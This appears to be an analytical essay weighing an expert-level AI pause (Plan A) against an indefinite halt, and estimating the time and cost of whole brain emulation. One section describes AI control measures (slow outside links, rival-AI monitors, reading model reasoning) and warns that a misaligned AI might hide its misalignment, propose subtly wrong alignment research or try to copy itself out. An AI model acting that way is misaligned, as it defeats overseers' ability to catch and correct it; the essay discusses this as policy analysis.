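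In the discussion of MIRI's draft, one advocate of Plan A was very sympathetic to a pause lasting until there were uploads or enhanced people, and would choose it in a better world, but worried mainly that such deals had often broken down in war games. A supporter of the halt answered that the two plans hardly differ until governments have the race under control. Both sides want superintelligence to be built eventually, and they need to track the chips and persuade the same governments. The main difference is what they would aim for next. The supporter said that once all of Plan A was in place, a shutdown would be only two or three steps further.

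That seems right about the politics of getting a deal, and it gives the two camps good reason to work together at first. But the choice would be harder to put off once the deal began. Under Plan A, companies would publish their training methods, and as one reader pointed out, nobody could undo that. If governments followed Plan A for five years and then decided on a halt, they would have to enforce it in a world where far more people knew how to build advanced AI.

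Plan A could nevertheless turn into something like a halt. Kokotajlo says the pause at expert level could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, and the advocate who liked the idea of uploads expected the plan to fall back on human enhancement in that case. By then, AI might have made emulation much easier. When a reader asked what companies such as Eon Systems would do in the scenario with years of help from powerful AI, a co-author conceded that it probably missed some important technologies. Expert-level AI could presumably speed up the modeling of neurons and the correction of brain maps, though not necessarily every experiment on living tissue. But to get this help, governments would have to maintain the halt with AI much closer to superintelligence than it is now.

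### Whether people could trust the AI

Supporters of the halt mainly reply that an AI able to do the hard part of alignment may already be too dangerous to trust. To manage this risk, Plan A relies on what AI safety researchers call control, meaning security that should hold even if the AI is hostile.

Alexander describes how this might work. The AI systems run in data centers with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search everyone who enters or leaves. AI systems from rival companies and countries monitor each model and report anything suspicious to people, who can also read the model's written reasoning. Researchers deliberately make some models misaligned and study how they behave. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan stops at expert-level AI.

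One author reduced the case to two conditions. Control has to work on AI as capable as top human experts, and alignment then has to be solved within a couple of years. If alignment takes longer, the pause goes on for longer. If control doesn't work on AI that capable, governments have to pause at a lower level of capability, where it does. AI at that level might be too weak to solve alignment, as Scher and colleagues expect early systems to be.

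Control also looks better suited to preventing escapes than to catching bad research. Guards can look for signs that an AI is trying to copy itself out of a building, but an AI that proposes a subtly wrong theory of alignment may do nothing unusual, and somebody still has to decide whether the theory is right. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people can make that judgment, whoever writes the theory. Kokotajlo, explaining why alignment will take more than a few months, similarly warns that a capable, misaligned AI might realize it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to. The same warning would apply to the AIs that do the research in Plan A.

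Under Plan A, Alexander would first use these systems for whatever work they can safely do to make them more trustworthy, and only then give them the larger problem. Some of the early work, such as finding flaws in a monitoring system, is fairly easy to check. But if people cannot check the later work, they have to rely on the earlier steps having succeeded. The advocate of Plan A in the discussion of MIRI's draft thought it plausible that controlled AI could do the most important research, but was not confident.

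Kokotajlo also has doubts. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but he still thinks every alternative is worse.

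## The case against waiting for emulation

Two groups reject emulation as the purpose of a halt, for different reasons. One expects emulation to arrive too late and help too little to be worth planning around. The other wants governments to stop AI, perhaps for good, and sees no need to upload anyone.

### Too late and too expensive

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (Binder, 2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, makes the most detailed argument that emulation would come too late. It was posted by the user djbinder, whose biography matches MATS's profile of Damon Binder, a senior biosecurity researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving. Binder wrote the main text with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Claude wrote most of the appendices.

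Binder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. Emulation without AGI's help would take longer. Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report on the field, guesses in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that the first human emulation could come by the late 2040s, but he allows for an error of 20 to 50 years. His guess depends on someone first emulating a brain of under a million neurons. Binder thinks the guess is for a frozen emulation of a generic brain, not a particular person's.

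AGI would speed this up by taking over work such as correcting brain maps, but researchers would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice and prepare a human brain. Binder allows 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons change over time, 2 to 4 months to check the results in a mouse, and 2 to 4 months to scan a person. Each step needs the results of the one before it, so the total is 7 to 20 months. Binder gives about six months as the best case and thinks more than a year is more likely.

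In a race, AI would keep improving during that year. Each emulation would also occupy tens of thousands of AI chips and run at most about five times faster than a brain, so Binder estimates that an hour of its work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the person it emulates. An emulation would therefore be worth running only for something that specifically requires a human.

One such use is to copy trusted people. Scanning would kill them, at least temporarily, and the copies might not be reliable. Binder thinks a slightly wrong model could produce someone who is in effect drunk or insane, since antidepressants, lost sleep and small genetic differences all affect how people feel or learn. Even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. Binder adds that researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person. That is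 true of living people, but researchers could record every simulated neuron in an emulation, so the difficulty would be in interpreting the data.

Another proposed use is to make an emulated person gradually smarter until they become an aligned superintelligence. Binder objects that if small chemical changes can alter a personality, a large increase in intelligence could alter it far more, in ways that would be hard to interpret. This is a serious objection to large changes, but Yudkowsky and Soares ask for modest ones. Researchers could also save a copy before each change and restore it if something went wrong, though some faults might take years to appear.

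Researchers might also study an emulation to learn what humans value. Binder replies that language models have already learned a lot about human values from human writing, and that anyone can interview living people without killing them. This is a good reply, but it doesn't affect the main argument for a halt, which relies on emulated people having human values, whether or not anyone studies them.

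### What early spending would buy

Binder concludes in the memo that emulation could matter only if a global moratorium held AI back while researchers finished the work. He then estimates what $100 million spent before AGI would achieve. He expects little of the early work to be useful later, because AGI could redo most of it, and the slowest step, working out how neurons change, needs near-AGI anyway.

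| AGI arrives in | Total spending on emulation before AGI | Time saved by the whole field | Time saved by $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 2 months | 0.3 months |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3 months | 0.1 months |

The best case is 0.3 months, or about nine days. That would matter only if the moratorium would otherwise have collapsed just before the emulations were ready. Binder puts the chance of that at about 0.3 percent.

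The emulations also have to be useful, and the moratorium has to exist. Binder gives a 10 percent chance that copies of trusted people would provide some safety benefit that nothing cheaper could. If they would, there is another 10 percent chance that world politics would permit a moratorium. Together these make 1 percent. In that world, Binder assumes that getting emulations in time would cut existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, by 10 percentage points. The benefit of spending $100 million is then:

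0.003 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.0003 percentage points

At that rate, a billion dollars would reduce the risk by 0.003 percentage points. Smaller grants do better per dollar because the first money saves the most time. Binder thinks $1 billion would be a poor investment but $10 million, with five times the benefit per dollar, might be worth spending. The calculation leaves out any harm from speeding up AI. Binder considers that harm negligible, but *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues the opposite.

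Binder calls the framework "deliberately very stylized" and does not derive either of the 10 percent figures. A government that had already agreed to a halt could stop discounting for the chance that a halt is impossible, which would make the estimate ten times larger. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky that unenhanced people will fail at alignment would also put the benefit of emulation well above 10 percentage points.

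### If the halt comes before AGI

Binder's result depends most on when the moratorium begins. The calculation assumes that AGI already exists and that emulation takes 12 months to build with its help. This scenario is close to Plan A, which would leave governments with expert-level AI that could work on neuroscience. MIRI's draft treaty would stop AI earlier, so Binder's forecast for a world without AGI, in which emulation is decades away, is the better guide to what would happen under it.

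AGI would not be available then to redo the early work, which could therefore save years. Binder estimates that a billion dollars is 10 to 50 times what the world now spends on emulation each year. By that estimate, $100 million would pay for one to five years of progress at today's pace, though extra spending does not always speed up research proportionally.

This change raises the value of early work, but by less than the jump from days to years, because the benefit in Binder's formula for the collapse of a moratorium depends on the time saved as a share of the time needed. Saving one year out of 40 is 2.5 percent, the same share as saving 0.3 months out of 12. Saving five years out of 40 is 12.5 percent, which makes the estimate for $100 million five times larger. The return per dollar would then match the level at which Binder thinks a $10 million grant might be worthwhile.

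Binder did not work out this case, and the other numbers would change too. A 40-year moratorium is much less likely than a one-year moratorium, which lowers the estimate. But emulations would be more useful if no AGI could do the same work at a fraction of the cost, which raises it. If a long moratorium were five times less likely and emulations were five times more likely to be useful, the changes would cancel out, but nobody has good evidence for either number.

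Some of Binder's conclusions hold whenever the halt begins. Emulation has little to offer in an unrestrained race, which supporters of a halt already accept. Emulated researchers would cost far more than living ones, and a slightly wrong model could damage the person it copied. An early halt makes one of Binder's doubts more serious. If people cannot work out how neurons change without AI close to AGI, a halt that forbids such AI might end before anyone had an emulation that could learn.

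Other conclusions do not hold under a pause. Governments would have stopped engineered AI before it could outclass emulations, and AGI could not make the early work obsolete. Binder also objects that the field is too small to absorb a billion dollars quickly. This is a good reason not to spend the money if AGI is three years away, but a reason to start training people sooner if a halt might last for decades.

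Early work might also be useful even if nobody ever emulates a person. A contributor to *Digital people could make AI safer*, an earlier forum discussion, thought AI would probably arrive first, but said the same neuroscience might lead to fast brain-computer connections long before full emulation. It is also an open question whether such connections would help with alignment.

### A halt with no uploading

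MIRI's own policy goal does not require emulation. In its 2024 announcement, MIRI called for a halt until people understood AI far better, could justify their confidence in that understanding, and could keep AI systems away from malicious or careless users. If governments would not agree to this yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later.

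A reader of MIRI's announcement asked whether some effort should also go into uploading. One participant replied that uploading was many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years away. The participant thought it would be better to pause AI, regulate it heavily and make building it morally unacceptable. Selecting embryos for intelligence might produce much smarter people in a century or two, the participant added, but they would still think a million times more slowly than machines. That difference matters in a race, but under a halt that worked, there would be no such machines for people to keep up with.

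Another participant ranked a moratorium far above uploads, and uploads above superintelligence built with machine learning. The participant argued that people are fairly safe to have around partly because nobody is vastly more powerful than everyone else, and that making an upload superintelligent would end that balance. After millions of subjective years, even the kindest person might destroy humanity by accident, perhaps in a physics experiment or by deciding that everyone would be happier in a hive mind.

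A defender of uploading suggested copying many people with different values and enhancing them slowly, so that none got far ahead of the others. The defender also argued that much more capable minds should be better at noticing and reducing risks. The critic answered that even the most intelligent and rational humans make mistakes.

The critic can point out that to have a 90 percent chance of avoiding a fatal mistake for a million years, a mind would need to keep its risk below about one in ten million per year. But this assumes the risk stays constant. If it fell fast enough as the mind learned, the total risk could stay small however long the mind ran.

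How soon the million subjective years would pass also depends on how fast emulations run. At Binder's limit of about five times human speed, they would take 200,000 calendar years. If Binder is right, the accident is a remote worry, but emulated researchers would also have far less time to think than Salamon hoped. An upload rebuilt as a superintelligence might not have the same limit.

Like the critic, the defender ranked a moratorium first and wanted research on uploading only in addition to it. The two disagreed mainly about how the moratorium should end. The defender said that if enhanced humans were too dangerous, alignment looked hopeless and a temporary pause would only delay the disaster. The critic agreed, and concluded that the pause should be indefinite, or last until the whole world wanted to continue and had democratically accepted whatever risk remained.

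A vote could end a halt without enhancing anyone, and it would give ordinary people a say in a decision that could kill them. But a vote can show only whether people accept the risk. To learn how large it is, they would have to ask experts, whose judgment on alignment Yudkowsky and Soares do not trust.

### Accepting human limits

One participant in the same discussion thought people should give up on transcending their limits altogether. They argued that humans are animals who cannot understand everything and will not live forever, and that policy should reflect that. They wanted society to hold technology where it is and concentrate on social harmony and the environment.

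A separate forum post described what this might look like over more than 10,000 years. Humans would remain the most intelligent species on Earth, with no AGI and no uploading, and everyone would die within about a century of being born. The post argued that the surest protection against a hostile AI is never to build one, and asked why so few people concerned about AI would accept such a future.

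Another participant replied that under a ban on AGI, people could still work on extending life, settling space and cooling the climate. The advocate of acceptance answered that without AI even modest gains would take many decades. It would be hard to persuade people who wanted those gains for themselves to accept that, so a ban would need a culture less focused on the individual and the present, which no treaty could create. The post's author soon had doubts too, and added in January 2024 that stopping technology permanently no longer seemed realistic and that even a long pause on AI might not be feasible.

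People can support an indefinite halt without sharing this outlook. They might want longer lives and still think superintelligence is too dangerous to build. But they would still need a ban that lasts. A ban with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year would have a 67 percent chance of surviving for 40 years, but only a 37 percent chance of surviving for a century.

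## How long and how much it would take to scan a human brain

The case for waiting depends on how long emulation would take, because a halt that might collapse in any year is less likely to outlast a long project than a short one. A large part of the work is scanning a brain and tracing its neurons through the images. A rich government could speed up the imaging by buying more microscopes. The tracing is harder, because with the methods of a few years ago it would have taken millions of people decades.

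### Two ways to image a synapse

The gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometers wide, and the thinnest axons, the fibers that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometers across. To follow them, researchers need voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometers. An ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometers apart.

For electron microscopy, technicians first stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes cell membranes stand out. A transmission microscope sends electrons through sections 30 to 100 nanometers thick. A scanning microscope sweeps its beam across a surface instead, and in some designs a diamond knife or an ion beam removes the top layer to expose the next. Removing a layer destroys it, so technicians can't image it again.

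The gray images show little of a synapse's chemistry, and labels can pick out only one or two proteins per section. Researchers also struggle to find gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells, which are about 2 nanometers wide.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue itself. Technicians embed it in a gel, treat it so that its proteins no longer hold it together, and add water, which makes the gel swell and stretch the tissue. A second gel multiplies the expansion. LICONN, a method from 2025, expands tissue about sixteenfold in each direction. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a standard light microscope can then resolve details of about 20 nanometers across the image and 50 nanometers in depth.

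Fluorescent antibodies can label proteins in the same tissue, so one dataset can show both the wiring and which synapses excite or inhibit. But antibodies reveal only the proteins researchers choose to look for, and each extra round of staining adds time. Large samples can also swell unevenly.

X-ray imaging is much faster but much less sharp. An international collaboration called SYNAPSE has imaged tissue at one cubic millimeter per minute. At that rate, a human brain would take a little over two years. SYNAPSE is aiming for a resolution of 300 nanometers, which is enough to map the locations of cells and long fibers but not to see synapses. A scan with 10-nanometer voxels would have 27,000 times as many voxels as one with 300-nanometer voxels.

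### Microscope-years

The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that, after downtime, each could average 100 to 200 million voxels per second. A mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimeters contains 5 × 10^17 voxels at 10 nanometers, so at the higher speed twenty machines would need about four years. Binder's memo describes this as a scan that took place, but it is a projection. A human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimeters is 2,400 times larger:

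20 microscopes × 4 years = 80 microscope-years for a mouse

80 × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years for a person

At the lower speed, the human total doubles.

Imaging 0.001 cubic millimeters with LICONN took 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope running nonstop would cover about 1.3 cubic millimeters a year, so a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. A faster light microscope, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million voxels per second, compared with LICONN's 17 million. If it could maintain that speed at LICONN's resolution, the total would fall 56-fold, to about 16,000 microscope-years.

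The table converts these totals into numbers of machines and purchase costs. The costs are based on an assumed microscope life of five years, so a ten-year project has to buy each one twice. Prices are $500,000 to $10 million for an electron microscope, $200,000 to $500,000 for the kind of microscope LICONN uses, and $175,000 to $250,000 for an ExA-SPIM microscope.

| Method | Microscope-years | One-year scan | Ten-year scan |
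|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | 190,000 machines, $95 billion to $1.9 trillion | 19,000 at a time, $19–380 billion |
| Expansion, present speed | 900,000 | 900,000 machines, $180–450 billion | 90,000 at a time, $36–90 billion |
| Expansion, faster optics | 16,000 | 16,000 machines, $2.8–4 billion | 1,600 at a time, $0.6–0.8 billion |

Maintaining an electron microscope for three to five years costs about as much as buying it. Binder estimates that a human scan by this method would cost roughly $100 billion, which looks low. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British medical charity Wellcome, estimates that imaging one mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million. Multiplying that by 2,400 gives $480 billion to $720 billion for a human brain.

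Binder gives two costs for expansion microscopy with faster optics. The first, about $4 billion, matches 16,000 finished microscopes at $250,000 each. The second, $1 billion to $2 billion, covers mainly parts, at $50,000 to $100,000 per microscope, and leaves out chemicals. Binder does not reconcile them, but the difference matters less than the fact that the microscope does not exist, which makes the figure of 16,000 a target. ExA-SPIM reached its speed at a resolution of 250 nanometers across and 750 in depth, far too coarse to trace every neuron. Combining that speed with LICONN's tissue preparation is a plausible engineering project, and Zanichelli and colleagues call it the clear path to scaling.

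Staff would be a smaller problem. Binder's appendix divides the brain into 1.2 million one-millimeter cubes, each needing 1.5 to 2.5 hours of handling over four or five days of chemistry. A one-year scan would therefore need 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, and a ten-year scan 100 to 200, plus people to build and run the microscopes. No comparable estimate exists for electron microscopy. If one person could watch ten machines, and each post needed five people to cover it around the clock, a one-year scan would need 95,000 operators and a ten-year scan 9,500.

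The appendix also gives each cube's expanded width as 16 centimeters, but a sixteenfold expansion of one millimeter is 16 millimeters. The whole expanded brain would fill about five cubic meters, so the laboratory could be much smaller than the appendix suggests. A harder problem is reassembling the 1.2 million cubes in software so that every axon cut at an edge is matched to its other half. Binder found no good public estimate of what that would take.

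### Storing the images

Imaging a human brain at 10 nanometers, with two bytes per voxel, would produce about 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 billion terabytes) of data. That is around 15 percent of the world's digital storage in 2025, according to an estimate that Zanichelli and colleagues cite. Storing it at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month would cost about $580 billion a year.

So the project would have to compress the images as it made them. Researchers have shrunk electron microscope images 128-fold without harming the later tracing. The same compression would reduce the images of a human brain to about 19 exabytes (19 million terabytes) and the cloud bill to roughly $4.5 billion a year. A project that owned its hardware would pay much less. A one-year scan would then produce about 5 terabits per second, far less than the roughly 400 terabits per second that the detectors at CERN's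 Large Hadron Collider send on after filtering. Recording thirty colors in expanded tissue would multiply the scan's storage, cloud bill and data rate by thirty.

A project could save more by keeping only the finished wiring map, but nobody knows yet which details an emulation needs. Scanning destroys the brain, so if the scan missed a necessary detail or the software discarded it, the brain could not be scanned again. This is a strong reason to finish at least one whole mouse brain before starting on a human one.

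### Why proofreading decides the matter

Tracing software makes two kinds of mistakes, which *ConnectomeBench* (2025) calls split errors and merge errors. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge error joins parts of different neurons. Even rare mistakes affect many axons, because an axon one millimeter long passes through 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometers apart. If the software failed to follow an axon only once in every 100,000 images, it would still break about 40 percent of axons that long.

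People have to find and repair these errors. In the cubic millimeter of human cortex that Google and Harvard mapped, expert reviewers needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron, and the first release included only 104 proofread cells. For a whole brain:

3.5 hours × 86 billion neurons ≈ 300 billion hours

300 billion hours ÷ 2,000 hours per year = 150 million working years

Fifteen million people could finish the proofreading in ten years. They would cost $3 trillion at $10 an hour, the rate Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders.

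A second estimate is similar. Wellcome estimated that proofreading one mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so at the same rate per neuron it would take about 120 million person-years.

The time per neuron could be different, though. Untangling just the nearby branches of one mouse pyramidal cell, a common type in the cortex, takes about 40 hours. At that rate, the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex alone would take 640 billion hours. But another 69 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and most are small cells that may be much quicker to check.

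Wellcome estimates that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, far more than imaging it. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) puts proofreading at over 95 percent of the total cost. It lists the other costs as about $300 million for imaging and $800 million for aligning the images and tracing neurons. With those figures, proofreading's share is about 86 percent if it costs $7 billion and 95 percent if it costs $21 billion.

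So far, teams have coped by leaving most neurons without full proofreading. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) reports 1,046,656 edits to the reconstruction of a cubic millimeter of mouse brain by September 2024. Proofreaders concentrated on the cells their studies needed and on the errors that most distorted the wiring. Only about 2 percent of the neurons had been fully proofread by early 2025.

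The cost per neuron has nevertheless fallen, from about $16,500 for the first worm map in 1986 to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, according to inflation-adjusted estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues. At that rate, the cost halved about every five years. Their online summary shows it heading toward about $1 by 2030, which would require it to halve every nine months.

| Cost per neuron | Cost of a human map |
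|---|---|
| $100 (recent small animals) | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 (projected for 2030) | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | $860 million |

In the Asimov Press essay, Schons expects the first human map to cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions. That is 1,000 times the expected cost of a mouse map, and the estimate assumes that software will do nearly all the proofreading.

### What tracing software can do now

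The best evidence that proofreading is getting faster comes from the fruit fly, where teams have finished the work and recorded how long it took. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer et al., 2020) reports over 50 person-years of proofreading for about 25,000 neurons, or four hours each. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg et al., 2025) reports 44 person-years of work by 29 proofreaders for some 166,000 neurons, or about half an hour each. Janelia's estimate for its zebrafish also works out at half an hour per neuron. Even at that rate, proofreading a human brain would take more than 20 million working years, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

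The biggest recent advance is PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025. It is a narrow tool that does nothing but reconstruct neurons. It proposes many ways of joining fragments, and a neural network that has learned what real neurons look like rejects the implausible ones. On mouse cortex it cut errors in tracing axons about tenfold, and its developers estimate that this would let proofreaders work up to 84 times faster. The essay for Asimov Press gives the speed as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. If this means an hour of a person's work, as the comparison suggests, a human brain would take:

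1.2 × 10^15 cubic microns ÷ 67,200 ≈ 18 billion hours ≈ 9 million working years

Spread over ten years, the proofreading would take 900,000 people and, at $10 an hour, cost $180 billion. A government could conceivably pay for it, though proofreading might then cost far more than imaging. Doing the work with 10,000 people would require software that cut the labor by another factor of about ninety, an advance the size of PATHFINDER's. That software need not involve AI that can do anything else. Whether a pause would let developers keep improving such tools is a separate legal question.

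PATHFINDER's developers tested it on high-quality images of mouse cortex, and it might do worse on human tissue or on images from a different microscope. Scores on a test set can also mislead because, as *Autoproof* (2025) warns, a separate benchmark may not contain the mix of errors that proofreaders meet. Autoproof's developers instead tested their program during work on a real fly map, and some of its corrections went into the map automatically. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) describes a program that corrects merge errors, but says large maps still need further proofreading.

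General AI models might do some of the proofreading too. *ConnectomeBench*, released in 2025, tests whether language models can do it, and much stronger models have come out since.

Another approach is to make neurons easier to tell apart before imaging. E11 Bio, the nonprofit where Payne works, uses viruses to make each neuron produce a random combination of 18 proteins. That gives 2^18 (262,144) possible "barcodes", which show up as colors in expanded tissue. Software can then match two pieces of a neuron even if the tissue between them is missing. In a sample of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

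Payne predicted in December 2024 that the team could map a whole mouse brain within five years if it imaged ten times more tissue each year. The sample measured about 0.01 cubic millimeters, so reaching a whole mouse brain would take nearly five tenfold increases, and a human brain about eight. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, also think mouse maps could soon be possible and human maps are further off.

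Barcodes would be much harder to use in people. Living neurons have to make the barcode proteins, so a person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before the scan, and the method would not work on brains already in storage. One of the better viruses for delivering genes, injected into the blood, reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. Unless that improves greatly, a human scan will depend on software that can trace unlabeled neurons.

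## How long it would take to make a scanned brain run as a mind

A proofread map of a human brain would not run without a functional model. Researchers understand the fast part of that model fairly well but know much less about the slow part, which covers learning. This gap is the main reason forecasts for human emulation differ by decades.

### From milliseconds to weeks

| Timescale | What happens | How well researchers understand it |
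|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages change, neurons fire, signals cross synapses | Well; the equations have matched experiments for decades |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | A busy synapse briefly becomes stronger or weaker | Fairly well; standard models exist |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses strengthen or weaken for longer, as in learning | Partly; models match laboratory tests but may fail in a working brain |
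| Days to weeks | Neurons form new synapses and lose old ones | Poorly |

At the fast end, the main open question is how much detail the model of each neuron needs. The simplest models treat a neuron as a single point. Others divide it into compartments so that its branches can process signals separately, and take about a hundred times as much computing power to run. Experiments on small animals could show which kind is good enough. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may matter as well. At a workshop described in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet complained that other speakers had overlooked glia and said nobody had adequate models of what these cells compute.

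Fast signaling also seems to tolerate errors. People who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. Learning is more sensitive to errors, because it depends on chemical reactions and gene activity that today's learning equations mostly leave out. Binder's memo therefore predicts that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would resemble the original person at first and then drift away.

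To get the rules right, researchers would ideally watch the same synapses for days in a living brain. But the microscopes that show a synapse in full detail work only on dead tissue, so they capture a single moment. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, light microscopes can follow living neurons for months, but only to a depth of about a millimeter and at a resolution of half a micrometer at best. That resolution is too coarse to show the molecular changes inside a synapse. Neurons in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly, but they may not behave as they would in a brain.

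### What a frozen emulation could do

Without the slow rules, an emulation could not learn anything lasting. Binder thinks it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It could perhaps answer a question, but it would not remember the question the next day, and it could never master a new branch of mathematics. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by whether they can learn over seconds, days or years, and alignment research would require learning over years.

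One possible way around this is to restart a frozen emulation every few minutes and give it written notes. Language models already work somewhat like this, since their weights usually stay fixed while they reread a record of what they have done. But a language model can take in a whole book at once, while a person can keep only a few ideas in mind. Many copies of a frozen emulation might help with short tasks, such as judging whether one step of an argument looks sound, but they could not replace a researcher who spends ten years learning a subject.

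### The cost of finding the learning rules

Binder suggests growing neurons from stem cells and experimenting on them in bulk. For each measurement, a laboratory would stimulate a neuron of a known type, wait a set time, preserve it chemically and record its molecular state. This destroys the neuron, so measuring a later time point requires another one. Each measurement would cost roughly $30 to $100.

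| Measurements | Microscopes | Cost of a one-year campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60 | about $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5–10 billion |

These rough figures come from one of the appendices that Claude helped to produce, and nobody knows how many measurements are needed. An invented example shows why the number could vary so much. Suppose there are 1,000 relevant types of neuron, and researchers test each with 10 patterns of stimulation, in 10 chemical conditions, at 10 later times:

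1,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1 million measurements

If the result also depends on the type of neuron at the other end of the synapse and on the synapse's recent history, with ten possibilities for each, the total becomes 100 million. Neither total includes repeats.

More funding would allow more measurements at once, but neurons take one to three months to mature. If each batch has to wait for the last one's results, a laboratory of any size can run only 4 to 12 batches a year. Most of this work might need doing only once, though. Binder thinks people differ mainly in their wiring, although genetic differences would require some adjustment for each person. Researchers could instead simulate the molecules in a synapse, but with present methods each simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one and would need computing that a pause might restrict.

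The fast part of the model needs data too, and recordings of whole mammal brains will not be available soon. The best optical methods record about a million cells 20 times a second, or 20 million readings per second. In the essay for Asimov Press, Schons estimates that a complete recording would need 14 billion readings per second for a mouse (700 times the present rate) and 17.2 trillion for a person (860,000 times).

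As a substitute, Schons proposes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* to train software to predict a neuron's activity from its structure. Researchers would record activity in small volumes of living brain for about ten hours each, then scan the same tissue, until they had enough paired recordings and scans to train the software. One experiment on mouse cortex has found that a synapse's size predicts its strength. Schons expects a feasibility study to take 2 to 10 years and cost $50 million to $100 million, and warns that the idea might fail entirely. Even if it works, ten-hour recordings would reveal little about learning over weeks.

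### Testing the model on animals

Researchers would start with an insect or a larval fish, where they can record much of the brain and then map it. Schons thinks a well-tested model could be ready in 3 to 8 years for about $100 million. The plan includes whole-brain recordings from 50 animals, with experimenters switching neurons on and off. Schons's estimate is the most concrete for an insect, but it leaves out much of the cost of making the model learn. The budget gives only "highly uncertain - no guess" for the extra experiments needed to model how connections grow and disappear.

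A mouse would allow a better test. Researchers could train one in a maze, scan its brain and put the emulation in a virtual copy of the maze. If the emulation knew the route, the scan would probably have captured a memory. They could then teach it a second maze and compare its progress with that of living mice from the same litter. An emulation with bad learning rules might remember the old maze perfectly but fail to learn the new one.

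Neuroscientists disagree about whether a dead brain contains enough information to emulate its mind. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories are stored mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. But the median respondent put the chance at 40 percent that a preserved brain, combined with recordings from other members of its species, could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The median estimate was 62 percent if the recordings came from the same animal. The lower estimate is probably the relevant one for people, because nobody can record a living human brain neuron by neuron.

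The Transmitter reports a related disagreement about whether to think of a memory as a set of strengthened synapses or as activity that can drift between neurons. In Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories*, a recorded panel discussion, one speaker guessed that researchers would struggle to read any memories from a complete mouse connectome. That would not rule out emulation, because if the functional model were right, an emulated mouse could use its memories even if scientists could not find them in the connectome.

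Errors that emerge slowly also take a long time to find. Even at Binder's limit of about five times human speed, testing an emulated person for ten subjective years would take two calendar years. Researchers couldn't compare the emulation directly with the original person, who would have died in the scan, so they would have to rely on earlier tests and recordings, and on people who knew the person.

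### A schedule for a crash program

Nobody has published a full schedule for a crash program, meaning a government-scale effort to reach human emulation as fast as money and staff allow. A rough schedule can start from Schons's estimate of 3 to 8 years for an insect or fish. The length of the later stages depends on how long each attempt takes and how many fail before one works. The times and numbers of attempts below are assumptions, chosen to show how the total builds up.

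| Stage | Years per attempt | Attempts, fast case | Attempts, slow case | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect or larval fish | – | – | – | 3–8 |
| Mouse | 2.5 | 2 | 5 | 5–12.5 |
| Monkey | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3–9 |
| Human | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4–12 |
| **Whole program** | | | | **15–41.5** |

In an attempt on a mouse, scanning and tracing the brain might take a year, building the model another year, and testing it six months. Attempts on monkeys and people would take longer because their brains are much larger and their learning takes longer to test. If the program began in 2027, the first human emulation would run in about 2042 in the fast case and about 2068 in the slow one. A 40-year halt would cover most of that range but would end before the emulation was ready in the slow case.

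While one team worked on insects, others could measure mammal neurons, build microscopes and improve tracing software. The schedule assumes that this work happens in parallel and that everything each stage needs is ready when the previous stage ends. In the fast case, the program needs a map of a mouse brain about four years after it starts. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, researchers estimate that mapping a mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years, so the program would have to move far faster than the field does today.

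More money could shorten each attempt by paying for more microscopes and laboratory staff. It could also fund several rival models at once, so that fewer attempts were needed. But researchers cannot correct a mouse model until they know how it failed, and scanning a person before the model worked in animals would risk a life for little benefit. The field is also tiny, and training more people would take years.

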